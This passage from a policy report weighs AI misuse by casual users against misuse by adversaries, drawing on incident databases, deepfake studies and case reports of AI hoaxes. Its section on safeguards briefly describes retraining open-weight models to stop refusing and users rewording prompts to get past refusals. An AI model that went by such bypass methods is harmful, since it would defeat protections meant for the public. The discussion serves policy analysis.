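Learning the trial's result lowered the median forecast of an outbreak only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%. When the forecasters imagined a later trial in which AI made people five times as likely to succeed, their median rose to 0.7%. They seem to have regarded laboratory skill as one obstacle among several. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review, similarly notes that access to biological knowledge is only one part of the chain leading to an attack. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put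 the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained several hypothetical abilities, including matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

### When small harms build up

The formula treats each harm as separate, so the ten-thousandth hoax counts for as much as the first. Kasirzadeh gives a reason to doubt this. She contrasts a "decisive" AI catastrophe, in which one sudden event destroys or permanently cripples civilisation, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken economies, political institutions and public trust until society collapses under a shock it could once have survived. She compares this to climate change, in which individually trivial emissions add up to a significant total.

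Her main illustration is a story set in 2040. Fake media have made public debate nearly impossible, household devices are easy to hack, governments watch everyone, and automation has destabilised the economy. Then a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and people trust their institutions and each other too little to organise a recovery.

If she is right, the case for adversaries cannot rely so heavily on institutions' ability to absorb small harms, because the harms may use up that ability. A parent who has seen five fake pictures of a fire at the school may ignore the sixth, which is real. The $5,000 average doesn't include this effect if the analyst assessed each hoax on its own.

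The argument shows how such a collapse could happen, but not how likely it is. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms, and replies that the complexity is a reason to build better monitoring and run simulations. That research is sensible, but until someone does it, there is no number to put into the formula. People may also adapt to fakes by checking more carefully, which would make later hoaxes less damaging than early ones.

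The story also doesn't support prioritising low-intent users over adversaries. Propagandists, criminals and governments deliberately cause much of the damage in it, and the final blow is an attack. Pranksters and careless sharers might add to the distrust, but preventing the attack would still be worth a great deal.

### Who is easier to stop

Safeguards in AI models may do more to stop casual users than determined ones. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, argues that it is impractical to prevent sophisticated users from misusing AI, because they can turn to open-weight models. Developers publish the trained parameters of these models, so anyone with suitable computers can run them. A user can leave out the developer's filters and retrain the model to stop refusing requests, with little loss of ability. Developers can't recall these models after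 they release them.

Rescorla thinks safeguards work better on models that companies run on their own computers, especially when users aren't trying to get round them. He expects that mainstream AI and social media platforms could significantly reduce the volume of sexual images by making them harder to produce and share, though some people would move to specialised sites. The 60% and 10% in the worked example represent this sort of difference.

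But not all low-intent users are easy to stop. Rescorla points out that prompts for disinformation often look innocent, as a request for a picture of a burning gym would. Such a picture becomes objectionable when someone presents it as true, which usually happens after the model has generated it. Careless users, such as the treasurer with the fire rules, need a reminder to check rather than a refusal.

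Safeguards on hosted models can also hinder adversaries without stopping them. Rescorla notes that an attacker who has to use an open-weight model must supply the computing power and accept somewhat weaker results. He estimates that the best Chinese models, which include the leading open-weight ones, have historically lagged by roughly six months to a year, though some recent models have been competitive on certain tasks. Even a few months' delay could give defenders time to fix some of the software flaws that the newest models can find.

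Rescorla wants more of the defence against severe misuse to take place after the model has produced its output. He does not conclude that society should worry less about such misuse. For biological and chemical weapons, he favours restricting ingredients and detecting suspicious orders for dangerous agents. For cyberattacks, he would give priority to protecting hospitals, power, water and widely used open-source software. If he is right, additional spending by developers on model refusals may do more against casual misuse than severe misuse, and governments might still do the most good by funding inspections of laboratory supplies.

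### Whether the two aims compete

The two aims compete for money when a budget is too small for both. In the worked example, with adversaries at 1%, suppose the labels cost $2 million a year and the filter costs $20 million. The labels prevent $15 of harm for every dollar spent and the filter prevents $5, so the labels should come first, even though the filter prevents more harm in total. Since both prevent far more harm than they cost, an organisation with $22 million should pay for both unless it has better uses for the money.

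The two aims compete less for specialists, since weapons testing and trust and safety work need different skills. They compete more for the engineers who build filters and monitoring systems, because both teams need those engineers.

Users will also tolerate only so many refusals. *Navigating Dual-Use*, a guide to cybersecurity refusal policy from the security company Irregular, advises providers to weigh wrongful refusals explicitly against the harmful requests that get through. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a filter for hoax pictures also prevented 60% of the casual harm but wrongly refused a million harmless requests a year. It would be worth having only if the average wrongful refusal cost the user less than $30. A filter for dangerous biology that saved $100 million and wrongly refused 100,000 requests would be worth having at up to $1,000 per refusal. Developers can be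 stricter about dangerous biology because few people ask about it, while almost anyone might want a picture of a fire.

These refusals mostly affect different people, so a strict biology filter doesn't force a developer to be lenient about pictures. But too many refusals of either kind can weaken both defences. Rescorla observes that systems sometimes refuse innocent requests, which encourages users to retry with a prompt designed to get round the refusal, such as a claim that they will lose their job. If millions of ordinary users learn to do this, an adversary's attempts may be harder to pick out.

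Irregular also notes that a provider can do more than allow or refuse a request, and that a more accurate policy can reduce both kinds of error. In the film student's case, a developer could generate the picture but attach provenance data marking it as synthetic. This would help a platform label the picture if the student's friend posted it as news, unless someone had removed the data.

Some safeguards work against both groups. Like Microsoft, Rescorla recommends limiting what an AI agent can do, and he would plan for the model behaving as badly as possible. He recommends this partly because attackers may feed it malicious instructions and ordinary users may give it unclear ones. If fire brigades and news agencies attached verifiable signatures to their real pictures, people could check a suspicious picture whoever made it, prankster or propagandist. Few devices and programs support such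 signatures yet.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, would put more effort into defences outside the model. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence against AI risks and say it must become central. A hospital that can run on paper for a day is better prepared for both ransomware and a careless update, and its managers don't need to know which is more likely.

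This makes resilience attractive when the estimates are as uncertain as those for biological attacks. But Kapoor and colleagues set out this position while announcing a new research organisation, and they didn't test it or compare the cost of resilience with that of other safeguards. Some harms are also hard to recover from. A hospital can use paper records to help it reopen, but a woman can do little to undo the harm once her colleagues have seen a fake nude of her.

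Kasirzadeh likewise treats the two aims as compatible. She proposes central oversight of the most advanced AI and a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share what they find. An education regulator could then add up the school hoaxes that a company's separate teams would each treat as minor.

### What a total leaves out

Expected harm is a sum, so it does not show who bears the harm. A loss of $5,000 to one person counts the same as a loss of $5 to each of a thousand people, although the one person may be unable to pay the rent. The users who enjoy a prank are usually not the people it hurts. If a filter slightly annoys a million users and spares a few hundred women from sexual humiliation, a calculation in dollars could show the filter doing more harm than good, depending on the price assigned to humiliation. Policy analysis has conventional prices for deaths, which is how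 Righetti could value 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion. Distress is harder to price, and an analyst who leaves it out will make low-intent harm look smaller than it is.

Another question is whether very small harms to different people add up at all. Suppose a fake video wastes two minutes for each of ten million people. Together they lose about 38 years, roughly half a lifetime. Many people would still refuse to let one person die to spare the others those two minutes, because none of the ten million suffers anything serious.

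Governments, however, routinely accept a few severe harms in exchange for small benefits to many people. A higher speed limit saves many drivers a few minutes and will probably cause some deaths, yet few people think limits should be cut to walking pace to prevent them. Anyone who refuses to add up small harms and weigh the total against severe ones has to explain why it is acceptable to add up minutes saved when setting speed limits.

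If many trivial harms don't add up to a serious one, the case for putting adversaries first becomes stronger, because much of the total harm from casual users may consist of brief confusion and wasted time. Fake nudes would still count, because each one can do grave harm to a particular person.

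## What incident collections and platform counts show

To estimate how much harm low-intent users do, an analyst needs to know how many of them cause harm and how bad it is. Nobody has measured either of these directly, but two kinds of evidence come close. Incident collections gather individual cases, mostly from the press. Platform counts take a large sample of social media posts and estimate how many contain AI content and how far those posts spread.

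Incident collections and platform counts both suggest that a lot of AI content circulates without any intent to deceive. But estimates of the share range from under 2% to nearly 80%, because researchers drew on different material and judged intent in different ways. The best evidence on reach comes from a Canadian election, in which AI images were fairly common but drew few views.

### Misuse that makes the news

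The 191 cases that Marchal and colleagues sorted by tactic and goal come from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. The researchers found the cases with their own keyword search and a monitoring tool that scans social media, blogs and news sites. The cases are now dated, because AI tools have improved a great deal since then.

In nearly nine out of ten cases, the misusers in the news used an AI tool's ordinary abilities rather than attacking the tool, and most cases took very little technical skill. The misusers usually wanted something from their audience or victim. Shaping opinion accounts for 26.5% of the entries in the researchers' table of goals, making money for 20.5%, fraud for 18.1% and parody for 1.6%.

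That 1.6% is only four entries. The table counts tactics, so a case with two tactics can appear twice, and the percentages are shares of 249 entries rather than of 191 cases. All four parody entries are impersonations, so they are probably four separate cases, or about 2% of the 191. Six more entries have an unclear goal. Some cases meant as jokes may also be counted under other headings, such as harassment, which includes fake nudes of high school students.

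A collection like this will miss most parody. The researchers searched for words such as "malicious", "victim" and "attack", but not for pranks, jokes or parody, although broader terms like "fake" would have caught some. Newspapers are also more likely to report fraud. Suppose people make 10,000 AI parodies and commit 100 AI frauds in a year, and the press reports half of the frauds but only four of the parodies. A collection built from press reports would then contain 50 frauds and 4 parodies, so parody would make up about 7% of the collection but 99% of the actual cases. Most unreported parodies probably harm nobody, however, so this bias distorts counts of uses more than counts of harms.

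The AI Incident Database, from which Hoffmann drew her six mechanisms of harm, records more careless use. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) groups the 148 incidents that the database added between May and July 2026. The largest group is scams and impersonation, with 27 incidents, followed by political influence, with 25. The third largest, with 19, covers failures in court filings, policy papers, journalism and other formal records, many of them involving lawyers who filed citations that an AI system had made up. Another 12 incidents involve synthetic media misused for purposes other than fraud, such as pictures of events that never happened.

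By that count, about 13% of the new incidents are failures in formal records. But Atherton warns against treating the groups as a measure of how often harms occur. For example, the database has a cluster of cases from Kosovo because he noticed some reports about its election and searched for older reports. A similar search for school pranks might have produced another cluster.

MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify every incident in the same database. The share classed as intentional rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and about half of all reported incidents now involve systems that generate images, voices or video. This probably gives some support for concentrating on adversaries, because the share involving fraud and targeted manipulation also rose. But the database depends on voluntary reports, so the same trend could appear if people had just become more interested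 in reporting scams.

### Political deepfakes that few people would believe

Researchers who collect political deepfakes of every sort, rather than cases of misuse, get a very different picture. Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, examined 70 from the 2024 US presidential election. They sorted them by whether they looked realistic and whether they flattered or attacked their subject, which gave four types:

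| | Flatters its subject | Attacks its subject |
|---|---|---|
| **Realistic** | **Glowfake** (10.1%): a candidate gives a rousing speech that never took place | **Darkfake** (11.6%): a candidate appears to have an affair |
| **Unrealistic** | **Fanfake** (43.5%): a candidate appears as a superhero | **Foefake** (34.8%): a candidate appears as Darth Vader |

The unrealistic types make up 78.3% of the sample. Wack and colleagues conclude that most political deepfakes are not meant to mislead, and that treating satire like a foreign attack would waste resources and could restrict legitimate political speech. They also find that newer tools were no more likely than traditional editing to produce darkfakes.

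The percentages are consistent with a small sample of 69 items, eight of them darkfakes. Even if these were a random sample of the election's deepfakes, the true share of darkfakes could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 21%.

The sample was not random either. Its items come from the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, which Walker, Schiff and Schiff (2024) describe in *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research*. The database's compilers start from English-language news stories about prominent deepfakes and follow the links to other articles and posts. At first they concentrated on the United States and left out audio-only recordings, such as faked phone calls and "leaked" tapes. *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement* covers May to December 2024 and includes audio. It has 231 deepfakes, more than three times as many as the sample. Neither total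 is a good guide to how many deepfakes people made.

The four types also describe how a deepfake looks, not what its maker intended. A comedian's lifelike video of a minister announcing a tax on walking would probably count as a darkfake, even though the comedian expects the audience to get the joke. A foefake can come from someone who hates the candidate and hopes to damage him. Wack and colleagues point out that an unrealistic image can sway people through humour or emotion without fooling them. Most fanfakes and foefakes also come from people who support a side, so counting all 78.3% as harmless fun would be a mistake.

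In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan tried to judge intent directly in every case on *WIRED*'s list of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. They found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases, or 39 of 74 (53%) if the four financial scams are excluded as a separate problem. They originally wrote that most of the uses were not deceptive, and later corrected this to half.

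A case counted as deceptive if, for example, it showed a candidate saying something he had never said. Parody, satire, open use of AI in campaigning and wrong answers from chatbots counted as non-deceptive. The largest non-deceptive group was campaigning, which included a candidate with laryngitis who used an AI copy of his voice to read out his typed messages, so few of the 39 non-deceptive cases involve pranksters.

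The case-by-case table hosted by Princeton University shows that non-deceptive content can still be harmful. Six of its seven cases of trolling or defamation are coded as non-deceptive, including a pornographic deepfake of the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Three cases of hateful images from far-right parties in France, Italy and Germany are also coded as non-deceptive, presumably because nobody was meant to take the pictures for photographs. Another five cases are listed under "overreliance", and most involve chatbots that gave wrong information about elections. These are relevant to careless use, but they record only what the chatbots answered, not whether any voter relied on it.

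Kapoor and Narayanan also estimated that none of the 39 deceptive items would have cost more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, for instance by hiring a voice actor or a video editor. They conclude that political misinformation is not mainly an AI problem, and cite a News Literacy Project count in which crude fakes made without AI outnumbered AI fakes by seven to one. Their argument is strongest for people who would pay a few hundred dollars to deceive voters. A student who wants a day off school would not hire a video editor, so he may make the picture only if he can use a free image generator.

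### AI content among posts flagged as misleading

On the social network X, users can write Community Notes explaining why a post is misleading, and X displays a note once raters with differing perspectives have found it helpful. In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) collected the 82,076 posts with such notes from January 2023 to January 2025. Based on the notes, a language model identified 6,024 of the posts (7.33%) as containing AI-generated content.

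The model then rated every post, using its text and any attached pictures or video:

| | AI-generated | Other flagged posts |
|---|---|---|
| **About entertainment** | 18.73% | 9.89% |
| **About politics** | 38.78% | 46.94% |
| **About health** | 3.80% | 11.22% |
| **Low believability** | 76.83% | 61.50% |
| **Low potential for harm** | 38.13% | 27.61% |
| **High potential for harm** | About 5% | About 5% |
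| **Author's average number of followers** | 596,041 | 881,884 |

The AI posts were on the whole lighter, less believable and less harmful than other misinformation. This would be expected if many of them began as jokes, but Drolsbach and colleagues did not measure intent, and a post about entertainment might be a prank or a fake advertisement with a film star's face. The AI posts were still about as likely as the others to be highly harmful. The accounts that posted them had fewer followers on average, but that average was nearly 600,000, which suggests that some of the accounts were very large.

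The ratings for harm and believability are less reliable than they appear. Three people checked them by comparing pairs of posts, one that the model had rated high and one that it had rated low, and they mostly agreed with the model about which was which. This shows that the model can tell extremes apart, but it gives less reason to trust the distinction between low and medium harm, the two ratings that cover more than nine in ten posts. The researchers had also told the model that every post was misleading, so it may have rated the posts as less believable than someone scrolling past would.

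AI posts spread further than the others. On average they drew 16.9% more reposts, 47.8% more likes and 40.2% more impressions (the number of times X showed them to someone). Some of this could be because they had more pictures or livelier subjects, so Drolsbach and colleagues used a regression to estimate the difference between posts with similar topics, tone, media, ratings and authors. In that comparison, AI posts drew about 16% more reposts, 19% more likes and 12% more impressions than posts without AI. The researchers acknowledge that they can't prove AI caused the difference.

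*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) studied the most successful posts rather than average ones. It also used Community Notes, from January 2021 to January 2026, but included notes that never won enough support to be displayed. Keeping only notes about pictures and videos left about 66,000 pairs of a note and an image post, and 86,000 of a note and a video post. AI had generated 16.3% of the images and 12.8% of the videos. Most of the rest were real pictures or footage with a misleading caption.

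To measure how often each kind of post takes off, Chrysidis and colleagues added up its reposts, likes and replies. They called a post viral if its total was in the top 1% for that month, with images and videos ranked separately. They then calculated a virality share for each kind:

**virality share = share of viral posts ÷ share of all posts**

A value of 1 means a kind of post goes viral as often as its numbers would predict. AI images averaged 1.56 and AI videos 1.25. Real images with misleading captions averaged 0.91.

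In a hypothetical month with 10,000 flagged images, 1,600 are AI-generated and 100 go viral. If AI images went viral at the same rate as the rest, 16 of those 100 would be AI-generated. With a virality share of 1.56, the number is 25, so an AI image has about a 1.6% chance of going viral, compared with 1% for flagged images in general. The other 75 viral images are not AI-generated, and most of them will be real pictures with false captions.

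Likes made up a larger share of the engagement on AI posts than on miscaptioned posts, which drew relatively more replies and reposts. People may have enjoyed the AI pictures without wanting to argue about them. But they may also have liked a picture because they believed it, and the number of likes doesn't show which.

### AI images among all election posts

Flagged posts are a poor measure of how much AI content people see, because most posts never get a note. Measuring this requires a sample that includes ordinary posts. For *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit. The posts date from 24 to 29 April 2025, and voting took place on the 28th. On X, the researchers searched for politicians' names and political hashtags, and left out reposts and accounts with fewer than 100 followers.

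The researchers then ran the images through a detector, a model trained to recognise AI-generated pictures. It flagged 5.86% of them overall, with rates from 2.2% on Bluesky to 7.9% on X. They call all the flagged images deepfakes, although many were ordinary illustrations or real pictures with an added logo.

In a test on 1,220 images from the same platforms, the detector correctly identified 99.2% of the real images but only 77.9% of the fakes. If it performed equally well on the whole sample, the true share of AI images would be about 6.6%, and roughly one in eight of the images it flagged would be real. Livernoche and colleagues are therefore right to call their overall figure conservative, although on this estimate it is only slightly too low.

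A second model assigned each flagged post one of seven intents: benign, non-political, defamation, conspiracy, propaganda, hate or fabrication (an image that imitates a real photograph or news picture). Benign and non-political images together made up 49.41%, although the paper describes them as "most".

These images drew very little attention. On X, AI images made up 7.9% of the posts but received 0.52% of the views, so an average post with an AI image drew about one sixteenth as many views as an average post without one. Politically harmful AI images received 0.12% of all views, roughly a quarter of the views for AI images, although the harmful categories contained about half of the images.

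A small share can still reach a lot of people. If all the posts together had a billion views, 0.12% would be 1.2 million views. But these figures make it hard to argue that AI images flooded the election.

### Why the estimates of intent differ

The figures that come closest to measuring joking or harmless use are far apart:

| Study | What it sampled | How it judged intent | Closest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
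| Marchal and colleagues | Press reports of misuse | From the press report | 1.6% parody |
| Wack and colleagues | Political deepfakes, found mainly through the news | From how realistic they looked | 78.3% unrealistic |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | A magazine's list of AI use in elections | Case by case | 50% not deceptive |
| Drolsbach and colleagues | Posts on X with a helpful note | Not at all | 18.7% about entertainment |
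| Livernoche and colleagues | Election posts with images | With a language model | 49.4% benign or non-political |

Selection by the press explains at most part of the gap between the first two rows, because Wack and colleagues' sample also began with news stories. The larger difference is that Marchal and colleagues were looking for misuse, while the political database accepts any prominent political deepfake. A picture of a candidate as a superhero is not obviously misuse, so it could qualify for the database but might be left out of Marchal and colleagues' collection.

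For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed fact-checkers, journalists and officials in Taiwan, and people who make or counter online propaganda in India. They found that the word "deepfakes" strongly shaped the misuse defenders expected and the measures they prioritized. Someone who expects forged videos of politicians may not think to record a silly picture, or a false one that nobody would call a deepfake.

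Using a model to judge intent creates another problem. In Livernoche and colleagues' scheme, "benign" includes satirical political content, but "defamatory" includes mocking individuals or groups. Most political satire mocks somebody, so the same cartoon could fit either category. The student's picture of the school gym on fire and a propagandist's picture of a burning polling station would both count as fabricated. The researchers report checking the model's labels for users' political leanings by hand, but they report no such check of its labels for intent.

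Even people find harm difficult to rate. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the same ten incident reports and scored how severe the harm was. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Several language models agreed with the reviewers' final, joint scores at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. Machine ratings of harm may therefore be no worse than one expert's, but the experts agreed little with each other. Drolsbach and colleagues' model had less information, since it was estimating from a single post what might happen if people believed the post.

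These percentages show that parody and other non-deceptive uses are much more common than a collection of reported misuse would suggest. Averaging them, or choosing one as the share of AI misuse that is low-intent, would be a mistake. None of them measures how many pranksters, satirists or careless users harmed somebody, which is what the critics need to know.

### How AI posts can spread further and still be seen less

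The two studies of flagged posts found that AI content does better than other content, while the Canadian study found that it does much worse. Both findings can be right because the studies made different comparisons. Drolsbach and colleagues compared flagged AI posts with flagged non-AI posts. Livernoche and colleagues compared all the AI images in their sample with all the other images.

Someone has to see a post before they can write a note about it, and several more people have to rate the note before X displays it. Obscure posts rarely get that far. The posts that Drolsbach and colleagues studied were some of the most widely seen on the platform, with more than 168 billion impressions in total, or about two million each on average.

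Suppose that people post 1,000 AI images, of which 990 get 100 views each and ten get 12,000 views each and a note. The 1,000 images then average 219 views. Suppose other misleading posts with a note average 10,000 views, and ordinary posts average 3,000 because politicians and news organisations post their photographs to large audiences. The AI images with a note would then average 20% more views than other misleading posts with a note, even though AI images as a whole would average less than a tenth of the views of ordinary posts.

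Account size probably matters too. Livernoche and colleagues found that the people who posted the most AI images mostly had modest followings, and they did not adjust their view counts for this. Some of the gap may therefore reflect who posts AI images rather than how audiences react to them. Drolsbach and colleagues did adjust for followers, but the AI posts in their sample were ahead even before that adjustment.

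The studies also differ in period and subject, since one followed flagged posts on every topic for two years and the other followed a single election for six days. A funny AI picture of a celebrity might draw attention in an ordinary week but go unnoticed among campaign photographs just before a vote. But selecting flagged posts would produce a large difference even if the dates and topics were the same.

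The Canadian comparison is the better guide to how much attention AI images get, at least during an election. The flagged posts are more useful for estimating what happens once an AI post has found an audience. A few of these posts account for much of the exposure, so the average post is a poor guide to the risk.

### A few credible fakes instead of a flood

Livernoche and colleagues conclude that the danger comes from a few fabrications that look credible enough to pass as evidence, not from a "flood of deepfakes". Of the available counts, theirs is the strongest evidence against the critics' claim about volume. If hardly anyone sees most of what casual users post, each user's chance of causing harm may be so small that total harm stays small even when they post much more.

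The conclusion also partly supports a focus on capable adversaries. Livernoche and colleagues worry about credible fabrications that are deployed strategically or circulate in a close-knit community at a tense moment. A propagandist is more likely than a prankster to plan the timing and find the right community. A developer who accepted this would put less effort into reducing the number of AI images and more into catching the few that imitate news photographs.

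Their evidence that credible fakes gain more attention is weaker than their evidence against a flood. Fabricated images drew more views than most of the other political categories, but fewer than benign and non-political ones, and the comparison does not adjust for who posted them. Drolsbach and colleagues found that, among flagged posts of all kinds, the more believable ones received fewer likes and impressions than the least believable. The two studies measured different things, since an image can imitate a news photograph and still make an implausible claim. But together they give little reason to think credibility by itself makes a post popular. A better reason to worry about credible fakes is that people who see one are more likely to act on it.

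People who mean no harm can also make credible fakes. The student's picture of a burning gym has to look real both to make his friends laugh and to get the school closed. So although Livernoche and colleagues' finding is a reason not to worry about the number of casual users, it does not show that the few dangerous pictures come from adversaries.

Other election researchers have reached similarly calm conclusions. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* argues that people have overestimated the influence of generative AI on election results. The longer report behind it, *Don't Panic Yet*, adds that focusing on elections can divert attention from other harms. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise set aside sexual images made without consent, which they call a real danger but a different problem. A finding that AI did little damage to an election therefore provides little evidence about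 these other harms.

The Canadian study covers public posts on three platforms, so private messages are one large omission. Such a count excludes a picture that a student sends to a class group, or a fake nude that a man emails to his office. It also misses copies of public pictures that people save and pass on to relatives in a chat. Researchers generally can't sample private conversations, so nobody knows whether AI hoaxes are more common there. They may well be more convincing there, because they come from someone the recipient knows.

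Views are also a poor measure of harm to a particular person. If thirty colleagues see a fake nude of a woman, their views would be a negligible fraction of those on X, but they may be the people whose opinions matter most to her. Atherton's list includes reports of students in Texas, Tasmania and Illinois making or circulating AI-generated sexual images of classmates. Ranking incidents by total views would put all of these below a moderately popular cartoon of the prime minister.

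Because the search terms are for Canadian politicians, they exclude most hoaxes that have nothing to do with politics. They would miss, for example, two items on Atherton's list: an apparently AI-generated picture that reportedly misled authorities in Daejeon, South Korea, while they were searching for an escaped wolf, and a poster that falsely announced an Indian actor's death. The number of people who saw the wolf picture hardly matters, because it only had to reach the searchers to mislead them.

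Careless users are missing from the platform counts because most of what they do is not posted on social media. The treasurer who emailed tenants a chatbot's mistaken summary of the fire rules published nothing that a detector could scan. Lawyers who file invented citations leave a public record, but it is in court files, and someone has to check the citations to discover that they are false.

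## Case reports of AI hoaxes made for fun

Five hoaxes that drew in the police or another public body between October 2025 and September 2026 show how a joke can waste other people's time or money. One picture can stop trains or send a search party to the wrong place. Counts of incidents and posts reveal little about how this happens. These cases are not a fair sample of AI jokes, because most never reach the news.

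### The "homeless man" prank

In October 2025, teenagers in several countries frightened their parents with AI-generated pictures of a stranger in the house. Police1's *'AI homeless man prank'*, an article on a news site for police officers, describes the method. The prankster photographs a room at home, uploads the photo to an image generator, types something like "add a picture of a homeless man on my couch", and texts the result to a parent with a message saying someone has got in. Some teenagers used Google's Gemini, while others used Snapchat's "Imagine" filter or a template in the video editor CapCut.

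In most of the reported cases, the picture went only to the family, and a parent called the police. Police in Round Rock, Texas, received two such 911 calls in early October. In Poole, England, an "extremely concerned" parent called 999 after their daughter sent them pictures, prompting an emergency response. OECD's *AI-Generated Prank Images Cause Police Response and Public Resource Waste in China* (2025), an entry in an automated monitor of AI news, records false alarms and police callouts in China too. In Oak Harbor, Washington, however, a picture of a homeless person on a high school campus spread online until police announced that it was fake.

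Nobody has published an estimate of the total harm from these pranks. Police1 links more than 19.7 million TikTok posts to the search term "how to do homeless man AI prank", but that figure includes tutorials and reaction videos, so it doesn't show how many pranks were played or how many emergency calls followed. Round Rock police said nobody was harmed. Police in Salem, Massachusetts, worried about officers arriving at what looks like a burglary in progress. Most of these calls probably waste an hour of a patrol's time, but a single shooting would do more harm than thousands of them.

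The OECD's monitor is inconsistent about whether the prank did any harm. OECD's *AI-Generated 'Homeless Man' Prank on TikTok Triggers Emergency Calls and Police Warnings* includes the software's classification of each news article. The BBC's article is classed as an "incident", meaning that harm had occurred, Yahoo's as a "hazard", meaning that harm was only plausible, and several articles from Bosnia and Serbia as neither. The classifications differ mainly on whether wasted police time counts as harm, so any tally of harmful pranks will depend heavily on whether the analyst counts it.

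The pranks were fairly clearly done for fun, because many pranksters filmed their parents' reactions and posted them on TikTok. Some also posted the police arriving at the door. Salem police also objected that the joke dehumanises homeless people, a harm that a count of emergency calls would not include.

### The Lancaster bridge

In early December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire and the southern Lake District. Nobody reported any damage, but a photograph on social media seemed to show that the Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster had partly collapsed. According to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge*, Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks, stopped trains over the bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it. The closure delayed 32 passenger and freight services and led to an unspecified number of cancellations.

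Of the five cases, this one has the best-measured harm, and that harm is modest. If all 32 trains had waited for the whole closure, the delay would have totalled 48 train-hours. The true figure was probably lower because some trains would have arrived partway through, although late trains can also delay others elsewhere.

Nobody has publicly identified who made the picture or which tool they used, so the motive is unknown. The person may have wanted to get a laugh, attract views or stop the trains. Network Rail called the picture a hoax and urged people to think before making or sharing such material. That advice is suited to pranksters and careless sharers, but it would not deter a saboteur.

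The government was then asked in Parliament what it was doing to respond to such stoppages and prevent them. In his written answer, the transport minister Lord Hendy (Hendy (2025), in *Railways*) said that Network Rail had treated the picture like "any unsolicited and unconfirmed report", such as a phone call from the public. Staff slow or stop the trains and inspect the site, while others check the report against what drivers have seen, CCTV, sensors on the structure and digital analytics. Hendy argued that doing both at once gives an answer sooner without compromising safety.

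He described an existing procedure and announced nothing new to prevent hoaxes. That is defensible, since a railway that already copes with hoax calls may not need a separate plan for hoax pictures. But the procedure only makes stoppages shorter, not less frequent, so if convincing pictures of broken bridges became common, each one could still stop the trains for a while.

### The Daejeon wolf

On 8 April 2026, a two-year-old wolf called Neukgu dug his way out of a zoo in Daejeon, South Korea. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1484*, police allege that a 40-year-old man then used ChatGPT to add the wolf to a photo of a Daejeon street and posted the result in his company's group chat. The picture spread widely online and reached the authorities searching for the wolf.

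The consequences were larger than in Lancaster. Asia Business Daily's *"I Did It for Fun"... Man in His 40s Arrested* reports that the city sent residents an emergency text saying the wolf had gone towards the junction near the zoo. Search teams left the hills they had been searching and moved to Sajung-dong, a district of the city. Officials used the picture in their briefings, and the news agency AFP distributed it but later withdrew it.

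The Star's *South Korea arrests man for spreading AI-generated image of escaped wolf* (2026), an AFP report, quotes police as saying that the image delayed the wolf's capture "by as many as nine days". The wolf was at large for only nine days, from 8 to 17 April, so a delay that long would mean that searchers would otherwise have caught him on the first day. That seems unlikely, because AFP also reports that he kept slipping away despite several sightings. A fairer measure would be the hours that teams spent in the wrong district, but the police gave no figure for those.

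Other accounts overstate the damage by blaming the hoax for effects of the wolf's escape. Kiolix Pulse's *One AI-Generated Wolf Photo Threw South Korea Into Chaos* (2026), an automatically produced blog post, blames the picture for a school closure that AFP attributes to the escape. The drones and the hundreds of police, firefighters and troops were also there because a real wolf was loose, so the hoaxer is responsible for misdirecting part of the search but not for its whole cost.

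The police found the man by comparing the picture with CCTV footage from around the zoo and then checking his use of AI programs and his uploads. He admitted making the picture and said he had done it "just for fun". They arrested him for obstructing official duties by deception.

Software labelled this incident "intentional" in the AI Incident Database, which is fair because the man faked the picture on purpose. But he says he was joking, so the rising share of intentional incidents in MIT's tracker does not necessarily mean there are more adversaries.

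### The Singapore crocodile

Pandan Reservoir in Singapore is popular with rowers and canoeists. On 20 August 2026, a landscaper working there for a contractor of PUB, the national water agency, told a colleague he had seen a crocodile in the water. In fact, he had photographed the reservoir and used AI to add a crocodile (Chua, 2026, *5 weeks' jail for man who used AI to create fake image*). The tool was Gemini, according to TechSpot's *A man could face a decade in prison* (2026).

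The landscaper's supervisor, rather than the landscaper himself, reported the crocodile to PUB, according to CNA's *PUB says AI detection tools gave 'inconclusive' results* (2026). The supervisor had reason to take it seriously, because people had seen real crocodiles around Singapore that year. Singh (2026), in *Fake crocodile sighting at Pandan Reservoir investigated by police*, lists one in the Keppel Bay area in late April and another off Sentosa Cove in May, which led to the suspension of water activities at three beaches.

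PUB heard about the sighting at about 3 p.m. It put up warning signs, told the rowing and canoeing bodies to stop all activities, and began a search with the National Parks Board, which hired a specialist to track the animal. PUB said that, judging from the photo, the animal was probably an estuarine crocodile, a species that lives in the waters around Singapore.

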